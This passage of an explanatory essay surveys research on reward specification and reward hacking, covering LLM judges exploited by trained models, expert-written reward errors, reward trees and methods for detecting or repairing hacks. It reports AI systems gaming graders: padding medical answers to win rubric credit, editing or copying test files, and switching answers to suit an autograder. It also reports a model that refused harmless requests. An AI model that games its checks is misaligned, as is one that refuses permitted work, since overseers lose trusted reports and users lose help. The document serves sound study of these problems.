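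The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks trained models have made a large part of the problem easier. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addresses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and others had long argued that it would be hard to specify what people value. He separates that problem from two others:

- An AI may understand what people value, but this alone doesn't help the designers, because the AI could lie or stay silent.
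- The designers may have a function they can query, which tells them how good any outcome is.
- An AI may actually try to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett's claim about the function is that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and would give that judgment when asked. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. In Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, an explosion satisfies a wish for distance from the building's centre. A designer who asked a language model to rate that outcome would get a low score without having written anything about survival or burns.

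He also quotes another article from the Arbital encyclopedia, which suggested that a program for working out human values from evidence could be much shorter than the values themselves. That article added that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a program had quickly failed. MIRI's technical agenda similarly noted that hardly anyone could write a rule that recognises pictures of cats, but people can specify a system that learns to recognise them.

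Yudkowsky later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, and that he never thought a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values. On this view, most of the work remains even if a model contains information about human values. A designer who uses the model as a judge still has to meet at least two demands.

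One difficulty is pointing the judge to the right concept. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith assumed that a large model represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Picking one out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, but the designer has to know which 13 bits pick out the right concept. "Good for the patient", "what a patient would approve of" and "what a confident doctor would write" may give nearly the same scores on ordinary answers but different scores on unusual ones. An instruction in English also doesn't select an internal concept directly. Shan and Shao note that the wording, the layout and the required output format can all change a judge's scores.

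The other is for the judge to stay accurate while an agent searches for its mistakes. Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10 and no good answer gets more than 9. One answer in 1,000 is a bad one that the judge gives a 10. The agent writes n answers and submits the one with the highest score.

| Answers written (n) | Chance of submitting a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
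| 5,000 | 99% |

Anyone who tested this judge on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably think it excellent. Barnett's standard of "about as good as humans" has the same weakness, since human evaluators also made more mistakes about a model's answers after it had trained on human approval. A year after the post, Barnett restated the main point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what users mean and don't follow instructions to a literal extreme. This is good evidence about ordinary use, but not about how reliable the same model's judgments would be as the target of a long training run.

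### Short explanations of what people want

A language model learns about human values from what people have written, which is one kind of human behaviour. The observer that Armstrong and Mindermann imagine also learns from behaviour, and looks for the shortest pair of reward and planner that fits it. Even if the observer knows a person's policy π completely, at least three useless pairs always fit:

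- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that follows π whatever the reward is
- a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that always takes the lowest.

All three useless pairs are close in length to the shortest pair that fits. Running the shortest pair's planner on its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. Each is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair, as long as the programming language can express these steps briefly. An appendix extends the results to complexity measures that include running time.

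Once π is available, all three useless pairs take almost no bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right pair takes many more, because it includes facts about bias that π leaves open. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people wanted has to separate the bias from the preference in every such choice. Observers from different cultures disagree about how to do this, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. The claim that the right pair takes many more bits is a conjecture, unlike the claim about the useless pairs.

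A good reply to the conjecture is that the right explanation, even if it is long, may also be the shortest way to generate π. Suppose someone chooses between fruit and cake 1,000 times, and picks fruit before ten at night and cake after. A list of the choices takes 1,000 bits. The explanation "wants to be healthy, but gives in after ten" might take 200. The pair with a reward of zero still has to produce π, so it needs either the list or those 200 bits plus a few more to discard the reward. The sensible explanation could then be the shortest one. Physicists face a similar problem, since a list of what happened, with no laws, can always "explain" a set of observations, but they still do well by preferring short theories.

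However, "wants fruit before ten and cake after ten, and always chooses well" is about as short and fits the same 1,000 choices. An AI that maximised the first reward would hide the cake, while one that maximised the second would serve it. The split between reward and planner matters here because the AI keeps only the reward, whereas two physical theories that make all the same predictions can both be useful. A preference for short explanations may rule out the silliest pairs of reward and planner without deciding between these two.

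Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply. They think people share many of these, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A designer can put one into an instruction, for example by asking the judge how much an answer would help people do what they would choose on reflection. The instruction can be short because the judge was trained on many human opinions about which choices were lapses. Experiments are needed to find out how well a judge applies such an instruction to answers from another model trained to fool it.

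### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues kept the written part of the reward fixed and changed the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, or GPT-OSS-120B, a larger one with open weights. All other settings were the same in the four main runs.

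Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. At every 25th training step, the researchers looked at answers to 300 test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then computed

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

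If an answer gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 50 percent. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the measure conservative.

| Subject and judge | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
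| Science, weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same pattern when trained against the weak judge in medicine, with a rate of about 39 percent at first and a rise of about 25 points.

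HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, showed the same difference. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at the end.

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36 percent of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of the requirement, such as mentioning one of two required things. In 35 percent, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during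 training.

Some of the strong judge's apparent mistakes may be fair disagreements. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. It scored about 80 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, and the panel members scored 79 to 81. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Each setting also had only one training run.

Consulting three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compute how probable the same model would find those answers with and without the rubric:

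gap = average per token of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)]

The size of the gap is the extra code length needed to describe an answer without the rubric. It shrinks towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unaided. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it couldn't have been used to decide when to stop training.

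The same test showed that the untrained model could already meet most criteria when it saw them. In medicine, it scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the rubric. After training against the weak judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

### When a strong judge applies an incomplete rubric

A better judge didn't solve everything. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without them, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

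| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of presentation, while 8.6 percent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of criteria on errors and omissions that they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, which a model can meet by adding a stock sentence.

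The comparison without rubrics also has a weakness. Its instructions told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and such lists are the trained model's typical fault. The trained model did improve on the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, but those criteria also mostly reward content (76.1 percent of the weight). The judges without rubrics still rated the trained model slightly lower on the same prompts, at 4.41 against 4.64.

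Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Written length as a guide to exploitability

The weak and strong judges applied the same rubrics. So a designer who counted the words in the rubric, or the bits needed to specify the reward once a judge was available, would have predicted that the model would exploit both judges equally.

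Adding the judge's size to the count doesn't fix this, because a larger judge can be less accurate. Among the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues considered for training, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4 percent of medical criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 50 percent more parameters, agreed on only 61.9 percent, mostly because it credited criteria that the answers hadn't met. These figures come from a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how either judge would hold up in training, but in Wang's experiments with judges for mathematics, the less accurate ones usually lost more.

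Adding criteria to a rubric could help or hurt, depending on what they reward. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt, and the model still earned more reward by writing long, less accurate answers. Ten more criteria of the same kind would let it earn even more by writing longer answers. Ten that penalised false claims and padding would lengthen the rubric just as much but might discourage such answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest trying criteria of that sort next.

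No model had been trained on the judges' overall opinion, so it is unclear whether it could replace the rubrics as a reward. It relied on the same instructions for every prompt and did not wrongly favor the longer answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested training on an overall score from a judge that could see the criteria, and the answers still became much less appropriate than they were before training.

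## Whether a readable reward is exploited less or only checked more easily

Mahmoud and colleagues used medical rubrics written in plain English, and the model still learned to exploit them. People who prefer readable rewards may mean that these rewards have fewer flaws, or that people find and repair the flaws sooner. The two claims need different evidence. A reward with four flaws that are each repaired after a day may do less harm than one with two flaws that nobody notices for a year.

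### Four numbers that experts got wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well experts write a very short reward. They asked 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

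The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. An expert could have assigned 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available training algorithm could learn from that. But 97 percent of the experts added rewards for intermediate progress, and 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. The rewards worked 83 percent of the time when food and water were in adjacent corners and 47 percent of the time when they were as far apart as possible.

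Here is one of the failures:

| State of the agent | Correct reward | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The expert's numbers look reasonable as marks for each state, but an agent can earn more under them by never eating. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way, a trip means nine steps at 0.3, about ten steps of eating at 1, and nine steps back at −1. That makes 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step, while an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 a step.

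Booth and colleagues trace most of the errors to experts choosing rewards by ranking how good each state is. In their study, 83 percent of the experts did this, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert pointed out that rewarding a hungry agent for not being thirsty could keep it at the water, but that expert's own reward function gives 0.5 in that state.

These rewards are about as readable as a reward can be, and more than half were wrong. The study has no comparison group with less readable rewards, so it can't show which kind has more flaws. It somewhat supports the claim about repair, since half of the experts named an error in their reward at least once before changing it. But they each tried about four rewards in an hour, and most still ended with a bad one.

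Someone can read the four numbers correctly and still not know how training will go. For example, one reward led to about seven times as much success with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

### Checking the ranking instead of the numbers

People may do better by comparing behaviours. Suppose a reward for a self-driving car gives a total of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, even though the penalty looks strict.

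Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to score a reward. A person ranks some behaviours, and a program counts the pairs that the reward puts in the same order (P) and in the opposite order (Q). If there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

If the person prefers the parked car to the one that crashes on a tenth of its trips, but ranks every other pair as the reward does, five of the six pairs match and the score is 0.67.

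Eleven practitioners chose between rewards for the same food-and-water task. They were 41 percent more likely to pick a reward that worked when they could see this score than when they saw only the reward functions, and they reported less mental effort. The study is small, but it suggests that reading isn't the best way to check even a four-number reward. The score also requires only the reward's outputs, so a designer could use it on a neural network that nobody can read.

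### Learning a reward as a tree of questions

Reward trees are an attempt to make learned rewards readable. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about the current situation, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude. Each route through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds a fixed reward. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, learn such trees from comparisons between pairs of simulated flights:

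1. Give each flight a score, so that preferred flights score higher.
2. Set the reward of each leaf from the scores of the flights that pass through it.
3. Add questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted.
4. Remove questions that don't earn their place, with a small penalty for every leaf.

For the leaf rewards, the method spreads a flight's score evenly over its steps. If flight i has score gᵢ and length Tᵢ, and spends nᵢ steps in the leaf, the leaf's reward is

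Σ nᵢ(gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

For example, two 20-step flights that score 20 and 10 average 1 and 0.5 per step. A leaf containing six steps from the better flight and two from the other has a reward of (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.875.

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three tasks for a simulated fast jet. A program used the true reward to make 1,000 comparisons between 200 flights. The table gives the median loss over ten runs, on a scale where 0 matches the performance of an agent that uses the true reward and 100 matches that of random behaviour.

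| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Chase an erratic aircraft | −3.0 | 4.0 |
| Approach a runway | 1.4 | 5.0 |

A negative loss means the learned reward worked better than the true one, perhaps because it gave the agent more guidance. The trees came close to the neural networks but had a higher loss on every task, so this experiment provides no evidence that readable rewards have fewer flaws.

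### A tree with more parts than the reward it imitates

The true reward for the chase uses four features:

R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

The best tree for this task has 17 leaves, and so 16 questions. It has more terms than the formula, and surely a longer description length too. But a person can explain any one score by following a single route through the tree. They could also correct the number in one leaf without affecting the other 16, whereas changing a weight in the formula changes the reward almost everywhere.

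The tree has the altitude limit right, and only 8 of 500 flights by an agent using it went below 50. It doesn't capture the ideal distance of 20, because its smallest distance threshold is 43.3. Anyone who knows the ideal distance can see this by reading the tree.

Bewley and colleagues traced two other faults to single leaves. Leaf 13 over-rewards being more than 73 units from the other aircraft. Its reward is based on a single moment in the eighth best of the 200 flights, and the method gave that moment an equal share of that flight's credit. Leaf 16 groups moments with very different true rewards and probably needs to be split again, perhaps by altitude.

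This is the best evidence for faster repair, since an error in a neural network is harder to trace to a single moment. However, leaves 13 and 16 stood out on a plot of the tree's rewards against the true reward, which designers don't normally have, and the tree helped to explain the faults only afterwards. The people who read the tree had also designed the method, and the paper doesn't test whether someone else, such as a pilot, would understand a tree of this size.

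### Readable trees that agents exploited

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022), the first paper on reward trees, describes rewards learned from real human judgements that were readable but wrong. In one task, driving a simulated car to a goal, the tree was learned from 62 people's comparisons. After training on it, the car sometimes drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind it.

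The reason is visible in the tree, which penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor and rewarded it for facing away from the goal. In the recordings that people had compared, the car always started facing right, and most of the successful runs went straight forward. Tien and colleagues' robot arm, whose reward was a neural network, learned to spin because of the same kind of accidental correlation.

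In another task, a tree learned from one person's feedback rewarded a lunar lander for being near the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed. Bewley and Lecue reran the task with the same amount of feedback, about an hour's worth, but spread it over more of the training. The new tree rewarded a slow descent and penalised a fast one, and the lander touched down softly. The researchers didn't correct the first tree by hand, and a designer could spread out feedback in the same way for a neural network.

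Other methods repair rewards without anyone reading them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written reward and trains an agent on it. People then compare the agent's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. On tasks from Pan and colleagues' experiments, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The correction is a neural network, so the repaired reward is harder to read than the faulty one.

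People can also repair a reward model early without reading it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that makes up behaviour the reward model scores highly and asks a person about it before any agent is deployed. In a navigation task, this almost eliminated cases where the model scored a bad or neutral state as good.

### Splitting a reward into features after training

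In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover a readable reward from a language model that has already been trained. They teach a network to pick out the trained model's answer from five answers to the same prompt, where the other four come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They use the network's score as an estimate of the reward behind the change. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits this score into a sum of features, few of which are active in any one answer.

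The next step needs examples of hacked answers. A program flags the features that add at least two standard deviations more to the score on these examples than they usually do. GPT-4o then describes what each flagged feature responds to. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists.

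Beigi and colleagues measured three things:

- Accuracy of the recovered reward: its rank correlation with the original was between 0.81 and 0.89 for five reward models.
- Detection: given one hacked and one normal answer, the flagged features would pick out the hacked one 86 to 91 percent of the time. The original reward's score would do so 68 to 72 percent of the time.
- Repair: in a model that refused too much, retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. The best rival method left harmless refusals at 14.5 percent.

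These are good results for repair, but reading played little part in them, because the program chose the features by their numbers and the descriptions came afterwards. The method also works only after training, and it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so someone must already know what the hack looks like. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warns that methods for inspecting rewards can miss problems and give engineers a false sense of security.

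### Reading the strategy instead of the reward

In the boat race, reading the scoring rule wouldn't have revealed the lagoon, but reading an account of the agent's strategy would have.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) gets readable accounts of reward hacking by optimising a model's instructions and leaving its weights unchanged. A second language model rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that produce higher rewards. In one task, the model had to link two words through a chain of stock phrases and then list possible faults in its own chain. The reward came from a language model that read the whole answer and could be swayed by confident claims. That judge's parameters are unreadable, but the instructions that led to hacking often explicitly told the model to present every link as valid.

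Biddulph and Carroll compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Among models that hacked often, an automated monitor detected the hack more reliably in the optimised instructions than in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When another language model deleted the passages about the hack, hacking fell and the true reward rose. That language model was told which hack to look for, but a person reading the instructions might not know.

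On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so the written instructions may miss some of what training can find. The models that wrote the instructions seemed to avoid proposing hacks, and most of the experiments used prompts that explicitly requested them. In rare cases, instructions caused hacking without describing it. Instructions also needn't mention a bad habit that the model already has. The experiments covered only hacks simple enough to carry out without written reasoning.

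Without a written strategy, an auditor has to work from the agent's answers. Wang and colleagues used a AI agent as the auditor. It sampled answers from across a training run, then narrowed the range to look for where reward hacking began. It succeeded in three of their case studies, mostly on obvious tricks with wording or format. In a fourth, it confidently reported hacking but got the starting point wrong.

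### Rewards that the agent can read too

A readable reward could make cheating easier if the agent can read it too. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, the agent can open, edit and run the file of tests that its program has to pass, so it can copy the expected outputs. The benchmark withholds up to ten tests per problem to help catch this. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), researchers told a small model how an automatic grader would award points, and in one conversation it switched from answer C to answer A "since the autograder prioritizes Option A".

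These cases show that agents can use what they read about a reward, but not how much difference reading it makes. Measuring that would require comparing results for the same reward when the agent can see it and when it can't. Reading the reward can also help with honest work, as it did when Mahmoud and colleagues showed their untrained model the medical rubrics.

Designers can often let people read a reward while hiding it from the agent. *sudo L7* (2026), another coding benchmark, copies its rubric into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished. *FrogNano* (2026) describes training with hidden tests and counts any attempt to access them as reward hacking. Hiding everything is difficult, though. In *FrogNano*'s setup, the project's version history includes changes made after the agent's starting point, so an agent that searches that history can find the official fix.

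An agent in training can also learn to exploit a reward it has never read. The boat found its lagoon from the score alone, and the models that Biddulph and Carroll trained by reinforcement learning found their hacks from rewards alone. Hiding the rule should therefore help most in a one-off test, where the agent gets no score until it has finished, and least in a long training run, where every score reveals a little more about the rule.
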